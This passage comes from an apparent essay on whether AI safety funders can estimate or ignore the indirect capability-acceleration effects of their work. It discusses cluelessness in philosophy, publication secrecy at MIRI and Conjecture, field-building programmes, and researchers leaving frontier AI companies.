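The study would have two serious gaps. It would miss anything the leading companies had borrowed for their secret designs, and ideas that spread through conversation or when someone changes jobs. The Hindsight report found that new science reached engineers largely through personal contact, and this is probably just as true in AI.

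### Forecasting a single project

Suppose the study found that 8% of interpretability papers and 2% of papers on testing for deception had contributed to capabilities. A funder could use those averages to decide how much to worry about a new proposal in either area. This would be a kind of forecast, like the one insurers make when they price car policies without knowing which drivers will crash.

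Forecasting which of two interpretability papers will help capabilities is much harder. The Hindsight teams worked backwards from weapons because scientists, especially in basic research, seldom know many of the eventual uses of their work. Knowing the broad category of research helps only a little, as the NIH's 35% and 30% show.

The size of an effect can also be invisible at first. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, a transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. They estimated that the gain from switching was several hundred times at 2023 scale. A careful reviewer who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated that gain. Some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better, so a test on small models would make a useful idea look harmful.

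Researchers sometimes forecast the indirect effects of their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model, includes a completed X-Risk Sheet. One question on the sheet is how the work might hasten capabilities or existential risks. The paper answers that people might become less worried about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies and countries to race harder.

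The route is plausible, and tests of the method would never have revealed it. But the answer gives no probability or date, so nobody can show that it was wrong. A forecast such as "a 10% chance that at least two published models use this method in training by 2026" would be easy to check. With a few hundred such forecasts, one could check whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, and whether the forecasters did better than someone who gave every paper the average for its type.

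For now, the premise that nobody can estimate a project's indirect effects is about half right. There is no good evidence that anyone can predict which of several similar projects will have larger indirect effects. But the NIH studies show that people can estimate average effects for large classes of research, and a funder choosing between an interpretability programme and a programme of deception tests is choosing between classes.

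## May an effect be ignored because it cannot be estimated?

Even if nobody could estimate how a paper or a course affects AI timelines, the argument for ignoring such effects would still need its second premise, that effects nobody can estimate should not influence the choice between projects. Philosophers have long debated a more general version of this premise, because every action has consequences that nobody can foresee.

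### Lenman's problem

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used unforeseeable consequences to attack consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong only because of their consequences. On that view, every consequence matters, including those centuries away. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a church musician who reportedly said that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

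Trivial acts can have large effects too. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change when a couple conceive and therefore which child they have. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the helper's choice. Lenman thought that unknown effects like these far outweigh the ones we can foresee, and that a consequentialist therefore has hardly any idea what to do.

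In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts that the unknown effects are probably larger than the known ones. She argues that they don't fade like ripples on a pond, because an action changes more lives in each generation. She also doesn't expect the actual good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit with equal probability, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average.

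Greaves answers that people should choose by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. There is no more reason to believe one story than the other, so the two possibilities are equally likely and cancel in expectation, even though one of them may turn out to matter enormously. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

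Greaves's answer relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its most general form it contradicts itself. For example, if someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that the principle still works in clear cases, such as the toss of an unfamiliar coin. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, thinks nobody can defend the principle independently, but practical reasoning cannot do without it.

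Greaves thinks a second kind of case, complex cluelessness, is a more serious problem. In these cases, we have specific reasons to expect one option to have better unforeseen effects, other specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Saving children's lives may make later generations larger, because the survivors have children, or smaller, because parents have fewer children when more survive. A larger population could be good or bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to think they balance.

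### When it is safe to leave an effect out

We can write the value of an option as

V = D + I

where D is the direct part, which someone has estimated, and I is the indirect part. If both stand for expected values, the first of two options is better when

(D₁ − D₂) + (I₁ − I₂) > 0

A funder may therefore drop I only if including it would not change which option ranks higher. This is the case if I is zero, equal for both options, too small to change their ranking, or favours the option that was already ahead. Being unable to estimate I is not a sufficient reason to drop it, because the ranking depends on how I differs between the options, whether or not the funder knows the difference.

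Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project does 100 units of harm, after allowing for replacement, if capabilities researchers use its results. In the first choice below, a funder compares two projects that test models for deception. In the second, the funder compares the worse of those two with an interpretability project.

| Choice | Project | D | Chance of use in capabilities work | I | D + I |
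|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Deception test A | 10 | 2% | −2 | 8 |
| First | Deception test B | 7 | 2% | −2 | 5 |
| Second | Interpretability | 10 | 8% | −8 | 2 |
| Second | Deception test B | 7 | 2% | −2 | 5 |

In the first choice, ignoring I makes both projects look better than they are but leaves A ahead. In the second, a funder who ignores I picks the interpretability project, which is worse by 3 units.

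Even in the first choice, dropping I could be a mistake if the funder can also keep the money. If both tests had a 12% chance of helping capabilities, A's total would be −2 and B's would be −5. A would still beat B, but funding neither would be better.

The funder does not need a precise figure for the harm. Call it H. The interpretability project is 3 units ahead on D, and its chance of helping capabilities is 6 percentage points higher, so the deception test wins if

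0.06 × H > 3, or H > 50

I only need to know whether H is above or below 50. Someone who doubts that acceleration is harmful at all would put H near zero and choose interpretability. I must also count indirect benefits as broadly as the harms. If later safety researchers would get 4 units of good out of the interpretability work, interpretability would be ahead again, by 6 to 5.

### Which kind of cluelessness fits acceleration?

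Field-building looks like a case of complex cluelessness. A safety course trains researchers for safety teams, but some graduates join capabilities teams. Warnings about AI may lead to both stricter rules and more investment. Each effect has its own mechanism, and nothing makes the good and bad effects equal in size.

The career records reduce the problem for ordinary graduates, because they give a rough idea of how many go each way. They hardly help with rare cases, such as a graduate who founds a leading AI company or one who persuades a government to regulate AI well.

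A stray insight is closer to simple cluelessness if the options are similar. If a researcher is choosing between two papers on the internals of neural networks and has no reason to think either is more likely to help someone train models faster, the risk is about the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison. It does affect the comparison if the alternative is a paper on liability law, which is very unlikely to help anyone train a model. Greaves counts even a very improbable effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way.

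Not knowing whether an effect is positive or negative is different from having equal reasons to expect each. One could argue that field-building is also a simple case, and that perhaps we should treat its net effect as zero, because so many people's decisions lie between a course and the arrival of AGI. But if a funder learns that one programme's graduates move into capabilities work twice as often as another's, the two programmes are no longer equal, even if the total effect of each is still unknown.

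*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, cluelessness may affect even the choice between two similar papers.

Complex cluelessness is also very common. Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree and having children. Most people make such decisions without being paralysed, but they don't usually ignore the considerations that are hard to weigh. Someone deciding whether to have a child would be foolish to consider only the price of nappies just because they can estimate it.

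### Making a best guess

The simplest response is to assign every effect a probability, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves grants that this may be right. Mogensen calls it the "Naïve Response". Lewis (2023) defends it in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, mainly on the practical ground that people decide better when they commit to a single number. Lewis also argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar judgements about which actions are better deserve some trust.

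The drawback is that a decision may depend on a number nobody can justify. In the second choice above, a funder who guesses that H is 40 should choose interpretability, by 6.8 to 6.2, but one who guesses 60 should choose the deception test, by 5.8 to 5.2.

Greaves (2020) says in a talk that she is deeply uncomfortable with acting on a guess like this. If she guessed that a larger population is good and gave a fifth of her salary to increasing it, she would know that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. Another donor might do so and pay to reduce the population, and their donations would cancel out. In the same way, one safety funder could pay for introductory courses while another pays to discourage people from taking them.

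Lewis's comparison with forecasting is reasonable for questions that somebody will eventually settle, such as whether a company adopts a particular method. It is less convincing for estimating how much a course changed the date of AGI, because no forecaster has a track record on questions like that.

### Using a range of probabilities

Mogensen thinks a single number understates our uncertainty, so he represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Under what he calls the maximality rule, a person prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. An option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on all of them.

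Suppose the funder can say only that H lies between 20 and 100. The interpretability project is ahead by 8.4 to 6.6 at H = 20, and the deception test is ahead by 5 to 2 at H = 100, so both are permissible. This differs from a tie. Raising the interpretability project's direct value from 10 to 11 would break a tie, but it does not settle this comparison, because the deception test would still be ahead by 5 to 3 at H = 100.

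So a range of probabilities does not justify falling back on D. The funder may choose either project, and sometimes must choose the one with the lower D. If the funder were sure that H was at least 60, for example, the deception test would be the better choice at every value in the range, even though nobody could say exactly what H was.

Mogensen uses the rule to compare the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. Under the rule, a purely impartial donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, even though saving a life seems far better than granting a wish, because the distant effects are so uncertain. Mogensen suspects that such a donor need not prefer spreading awareness of the dangers of AI either, because there is little good evidence that this work achieves its aims.

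The obvious objection to the rule is that it permits too much. It can also let someone turn down a certain gain. For example, one bet might pay $15 if an event of very unclear probability does not happen and lose $10 if it does, while a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but the rule allows a person to refuse each in turn. Under a stricter rule, a person would judge each option by its lowest expected value, and would choose the deception test in the example because its worst case is 5 and not 2. Mogensen thinks that requiring such pessimism is unreasonable. No rule he considers is clearly best, and he is still inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists.

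### A formal case for setting effects aside

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offer the most careful defence of ignoring effects we are clueless about. They propose dividing an action's value according to who receives it, setting aside the people for whom nobody can say which option is better, and choosing what is best for the rest.

In their version of Mogensen's example, bed nets are worth 10 to one child and a wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor funds bed nets. The expected total is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. If the effects on future generations are ignored, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the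 wish.

The simplest form of this method can choose an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose project A gives 1 unit of benefit to today's users and 10 to one of two countries, while project B gives 20 to the other country. Nobody knows which country would benefit from which project. B is better either way, with a total of 20 units against 11. But nobody can say which project is better for each country, so the method ignores the effects on both countries and chooses A because it benefits today's users.

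Kollin and colleagues prefer a second form, which avoids this mistake by looking for the largest groups of people for whom a comparison is possible. Both forms can still rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but Kollin and colleagues argue that suitable rules for choosing can prevent such cycles from causing losses.

Even if the method is sound, a safety funder cannot use it to ignore acceleration and still count all the other effects. The direct benefit of safety research and the harm from acceleration fall largely on the same people, those who live through the arrival of advanced AI. If nobody can say whether a project is good or bad for them, the method excludes them from the assessment, and with them the project's main benefit. The funder might then have to choose between safety projects by how much they improve this year's chatbots. Kollin and colleagues conclude that their approach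 favours work with near-term benefits.

### Rules of thumb

Ignoring effects that nobody can estimate is a rule of thumb that saves time and makes it harder for researchers to justify a favourite project with a long story about its distant effects. Greaves compares it to looking only under the lamppost because it is dark everywhere else. She finds the rule tempting but doesn't think it is right.

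The rule should work well for a laboratory choosing among similar experiments, since their indirect effects are probably similar too, but badly for a funder choosing between a course and a theory paper. A better rule might be to ignore indirect effects unless someone can name a specific way that one option would produce them and the other would not. That would still leave hard cases, because people can think of a way for almost anything to have indirect effects.

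DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, objects that we need some reason to believe that following a rule of thumb leads to better consequences. The rule's past success may not be enough if the new problem is much larger or works differently.

### Paying for more information

A funder could also pay for a study before choosing. Suppose H is equally likely to be 20 or 100. Without further information, the funder should choose the deception test, which has an expected value of 5.8, compared with 5.2 for interpretability. If a study revealed H first, the funder could choose interpretability when H is 20, for a value of 8.4, and the deception test when H is 100, for a value of 5. The average is 6.7, so the study is worth up to 0.9 units for this one decision. If it informed 100 similar decisions, it would be worth up to 90.

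A study is useless if it can't change any decision, and many long-run effects may be impossible to study. One participant in the discussion of *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* saw no good reason to spend time trying to determine the effects of malaria donations more than 30 years away. That objection is weaker for indirect acceleration, because much of it happens within a few years, as it did with human feedback. Funders could learn a good deal from studying such cases about how likely adoption is and how quickly it happens, though less about how much harm an earlier AGI would do.

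Greaves herself favours looking for projects whose long-run effects are easier to judge, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. AI safety research is an obvious candidate, but a safety project that also brings dangerous AI sooner might increase the risk of extinction. Switching to such projects therefore makes it more important to study acceleration.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

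All these responses assume that people can at least list the important possibilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they can't. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only in vague terms, such as "AI takes over", which cover very different futures. Any precise expected value for such a category would be arbitrary.

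DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is currently justified in preferring one action to another on the grounds that it is better for everyone, everywhere, over all time. AI safety is one of the main examples. Research on controlling AI systems might prevent a takeover, but it might also accelerate capabilities, make companies complacent or attract people who would otherwise have done something more useful.

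If this argument succeeds, direct effects are no better a guide than indirect ones, so it can't justify ignoring indirect effects alone. A training method may make a chatbot more honest this year, but whether that is good for everyone over all time depends on the same unknown futures.

Greaves and William MacAskill reject DiGiovanni's conclusion. They think unawareness is no more of a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, since people can still weigh vague possibilities against each other. Another critic points out that we also overlook possible consequences in everyday decisions, without becoming clueless. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms much better and have more experience of what works. In August 2026, the EA Forum held *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an event for responses to this work.

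The argument is also much weaker when the aim is narrower. A funder who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years does not have to compare every possible future of the universe. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have repeatedly succeeded in similar cases. Safety funders partly understand the mechanisms, because they know several of the routes by which their grants could speed up AI. But they can't yet show repeated success, because nobody has scored their predictions about which grants would speed it up.

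## What do funders and researchers do about it in practice?

Funders and researchers have to act without a record of whose predictions about acceleration came true, so they rely on rough rules. Some restrict what they publish. Others judge a training programme by where its graduates go, or fund many programmes and assess each one separately. Researchers also have to decide whether to work for the companies that build the most capable systems.

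### Keeping results private

The strictest well-known rule came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. From 2018 it kept most new results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), it adopted the rule because its researchers were working on basic questions, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and did not think they could tell in advance which answers would also help people build more capable AI.

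MIRI thought it could take five or ten years to find out whether its own results were more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users can see how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely have shared it with everyone. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

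This reason for secrecy is weaker if AGI is close, because a new theory would have no time to change how people build AI. MIRI itself made this point, but did not want a policy that was safe only on short timelines. If Jurkovic's forecast of superintelligence around 2028 is right, slow theoretical work needs much less secrecy today than it seemed to need in 2018.

MIRI also expected the rule to speed up its own research. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new rule, they could discuss ideas with colleagues first and consider later whether to share them more widely.

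MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, get comments from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth funding, and keeping secrets would take time. Outside researchers would also lose the use of its results, but this worried MIRI least because hardly anyone was using its ideas. Most of this is MIRI's judgement of its own policy, and outsiders can't check it because they don't know what the results were.

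In 2024 MIRI shifted towards policy and outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, arguing that people who can't speed up alignment have to slow down capabilities. The 2018 rule now matters much less, whether or not MIRI still formally has it, because there is less research for it to cover. Outreach could also speed up AI in a different way, by drawing attention to powerful AI, and keeping research results private doesn't reduce that risk.

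Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, wrote a more detailed procedure. It thought that anyone doing serious alignment work on current kinds of AI would almost certainly come across ideas that increase capabilities. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classes each project as secret, private or public. Each secret or private project has a document listing everyone who knows about it, and ideally nobody else knows how many secret projects there are. One coordinator, the chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

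One reader complained that Conjecture's 2022 policy was mostly a procedure. Apart from a short list of examples, it left project leads and the coordinator to judge which ideas were dangerous. The criticism is fair, but the problem is hard to fix because nobody has shown that they can predict which of several similar projects will help capabilities. The policy is still on Conjecture's website, though that doesn't show how strictly staff apply it.

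Anthropic has described a looser rule. The company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases.

Publication rules also don't stop an organisation from using its own results. OpenAI went from scaling laws to GPT-3 in four months, and some of the people who did its early work on human feedback also worked on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had published nothing, its competitors would have learned less, but it could still have built both products. Secrecy is therefore a much better safeguard at a nonprofit that trains no large models than at a company that does.

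### The 2023 debate over interpretability

Some safety researchers on Twitter worried about H3, the architecture whose designers drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads. According to a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, this worry was one reason for a 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. The commenter, who had taken part in the discussion behind the 2023 post, didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much.

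The post argued that the decision depends mainly on how easily the work advances alignment compared with capabilities, and gave no general answer. One sceptic replied that interpretability needs no special caution. In the sceptic's view, researchers in interpretability or any other field should hold back a particular result if they strongly suspect it would advance capabilities, as physicists held back some work on nuclear fission.

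Others wanted more secrecy. One longtime supporter of interpretability thought researchers should stop publishing if they came to understand models well enough to significantly advance the most capable ones. To limit the harm this would do to safety, the supporter suggested a network across organisations whose members would share results freely and promise not to use them for capabilities. A stricter proposal would have kept nearly all ideas about AI among trusted alignment researchers, because capabilities researchers outnumber them and have far more resources.

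A network like this would have trouble keeping its secrets as it grew. Suppose it has 100 members and each has a 3% chance of moving to a capabilities job in any given year. The chance that nobody moves in the first year is

0.97^100 ≈ 5%

People who move will still know what they learned, even if they keep their promise. A network of five people would have an 86% chance of losing no one during the year, but its members would have far fewer people to learn from.

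The main objection to all these proposals is that secrecy slows safety more than capabilities. One reason to believe this is that thousands of people are looking for ways to make models more capable, so they will probably find a useful trick before long. Far fewer are looking for ideas that help only with safety.

Suppose a paper contains both a training trick and a method for detecting hidden functions in a model. If the paper stays private, AI companies find the trick themselves after one year, but other safety researchers don't find the method until three years after that. Once the companies have caught up, little of the delay to AI remains, as with Anthropic's six-week pause, while safety researchers still lack the method. This objection to secrecy is much weaker if nobody else is likely to find the trick before AGI arrives. It also doesn't apply if the researchers can publish the method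 without the trick, but with human feedback the useful trick and the safety method were the same thing.

One alignment researcher compromises by keeping an important idea private if developers are bound to discover it on the way to AGI, then discussing it freely once somebody else publishes it. Secrecy gains time only until that publication, but it also stops holding back safety research at that point. The researcher prefers deciding case by case to any blanket policy, but finds the decisions stressful and never learns whether they were right.

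The debate did not lead to a shared rule. Researchers still publish a lot of interpretability work, and Goodfire now publishes methods for using interpretability to train models.

### Judging programmes by where they send people

None of these policies covers careers, but Habryka's test of incentives does. It favours programmes that lead people to help others understand AI over those that lead them to build more powerful systems or gain power themselves. He thinks programmes that fail the test are predictably bad, partly because they undermine what other programmes have achieved.

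Habryka was fairly confident about whole classes of programmes and said he would be happy to register predictions about them. He also said that many individual organisations would have the opposite effect from the rest of their class. This is about as much as the evidence allows, since people can estimate averages for a class better than they can predict single cases. To apply the test, a funder only needs to know where graduates work and what their employers reward, and doesn't have to estimate timelines.

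However, it would have missed two of the cases described earlier, because good information can be useful to people who want to speed AI up. Epoch AI's staff had good reasons to help others understand AI, but three of them left to found Mechanize. METR also exists to inform people, and a venture capital firm used its graph to argue for betting on AI agents.

The test could also have a serious drawback, because some safety research needs access to unreleased models. A funder who avoided every programme that supplies company safety teams would leave that research to people who came through other routes. Habryka offered his test as the best short version of a more complicated judgement, and it doesn't specify how many graduates a programme may send to AI companies before it counts as harmful.

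### Funding widely and checking each project

Coefficient Giving is more permissive. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, about a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, student groups and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

Bergal's basic argument for field-building is that recruiting multiplies a person's effect. Someone who spends a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to work on safety adds nearly a whole career to the field. Recruiting multiplies the person's effect just as much if the friend ends up training larger models, so the argument shows that field-building has a large effect, but not that the effect is good.

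She acknowledges in her post that field-building can do harm in three ways, by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. The list does not include acceleration, although some people in the third group might cause it. Bergal addressed acceleration in the comments, where she predicted that for most programmes the ratio between people added to safety and people who meaningfully accelerate AI would look extremely favourable.

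Bergal still expects a net benefit, because she thinks the movement's past work did much more good than harm and that new programmes will accelerate AI much less. She is optimistic only about projects run by thoughtful people who know the field well, and she encourages sceptics to look for particular projects they could support. MATS's 8:1 ratio fits her prediction, but it counts jobs, and programmes with worse ratios may not publish them.

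Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Bergal another reason for funding broadly. He said any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS in its early days now looks badly mistaken. But he was judging MATS by the large amount of safety research it has helped to produce, and did not mention its alumni who work on AI capabilities.

Bergal and Habryka might disagree about some of Bergal's examples. Gabriel Wu joined a student group at Harvard, later ran it, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal presents this as a success. Under Habryka's test, a student group that often led members to jobs like his could look harmful, because OpenAI has strong incentives to build more powerful AI. Whether Wu's job helps depends on what he does there, and a funder can find that out much more easily for one person than for hundreds.

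Judging projects individually takes a lot of staff time, which is its main drawback. In 2025 the team gave away about $14 million per staff member, so it can't have spent much time following what happened to each person its grants reached. Cotra's 2023 survey of safety experts, done at the same funder, is an example of a closer look.

### Leaving the frontier companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

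A month later, Bengio asked such people to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejected the argument that each company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals would use it less responsibly. He wrote that he had played down warnings about his own field for years so that he could keep doing work he loved.

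Bengio did not condemn people who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work, and he told his readers that LawZero and similar groups needed people like them.

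Joe Benton had already made such a move. He left Anthropic for METR because he thought competition pushed every leading company to invest too little in safety, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). His work could still speed up AI, since METR's measurements can attract investors to AI, but he no longer works for a company that could use his work to sell its next model.

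Part of the case for staying at an AI company is that staff can influence it. In October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were leading a rebellion inside their own companies. Anthropic announced its six-week delay about two months later, but it is unclear whether pressure from staff contributed.

Influence has limits too. The day after Bengio's letter came out, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that three former safety researchers had accused OpenAI of firing them for their warnings. OpenAI denied it. If the researchers are right, staff who press hardest for caution may not be able to stay.

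Some jobs are also hard to do outside an AI company. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Someone outside Anthropic could publish advice on the subject but would have much less say in what the company did. The same work may make Claude more pleasant to use, and so easier to sell.

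*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, says the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. When the charity updated the guide in May 2024, it was more worried about such jobs than a year earlier, but still thought some people should take them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that people who have left a leading company find their opinions respected, which is an argument for working at one for a while and then leaving. It also notes that they can easily raise venture capital, so some may found the next AI company.

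People on both sides rely on assumptions about who would fill the job. Suppose a researcher's safety work inside a company is worth a, the work they could do outside is worth b, and a successor would do a fraction r of what they do now. Ignoring any acceleration, leaving helps safety if

b + r × a > a, or b > (1 − r) × a

People often defend taking a job at an AI company by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The same assumption makes it easier to justify leaving, as long as the successor doesn't give up equally useful safety work elsewhere. If the successor would do the job 80% as well, work outside the company needs to be worth only a fifth as much as the work inside it.

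When a company can easily replace a researcher, one departure hardly slows it down. Bengio's call would affect the pace of AI more if many people left at once, because the company could not replace them all quickly. A researcher with rare skills is harder to replace. If a replacement would provide only a tenth of the value of that researcher's work (r = 0.1), leaving makes sense only if the outside work is worth at least nine-tenths as much as the current job, or if the job itself speeds up AI a good deal.

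Those who stay can at least review the decision regularly. The researcher who withholds ideas case by case suggests they ask what they are actually working on, whether they are still arguing for the changes they hoped to make, and whether colleagues' opinions have influenced their own for bad reasons. This matters because, as Coxon told TIME, many colleagues had resigned themselves to the race and simply tried to do their own part safely.

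### Which routes the rules cover

The rules cover careers and technical insights best. No general rule covers investment that follows from warnings or measurements, and Cotra's survey applied to only one set of grants. The effect of safer products on sales gets even less coverage. People who leave company safety teams stop contributing to that effect, but the X-Risk Sheet counts commercial usefulness as an advantage.

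New companies are another gap in these measures. Careful selection or Habryka's test may reduce the number of founders who come out of the safety field, but neither affects how rivals respond once a company exists. Some individuals have their own rules about investing in such companies, as Wei Dai did when he turned Anthropic down. Overall, the measures do least about rivals' reactions and new investment, which could speed up AI far more than a few dozen graduates taking engineering jobs.

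| Rule | Careers | New companies | Attention and investment | Technical insights | Safer products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping results private | No | No | Only for private test results | Yes, except use by the same organisation | No |
| Benchmark checks and the X-Risk Sheet | No | No | Only if researchers think of it | Partly | No |
| MATS's selection of scholars | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
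| Habryka's test | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly, through company safety jobs |
| Coefficient Giving's project-by-project judgement | Yes | Partly | Once, in Cotra's survey | No general rule | No |
| Leaving frontier companies | Yes | No | No | Partly, by denying the company new ideas | Partly |
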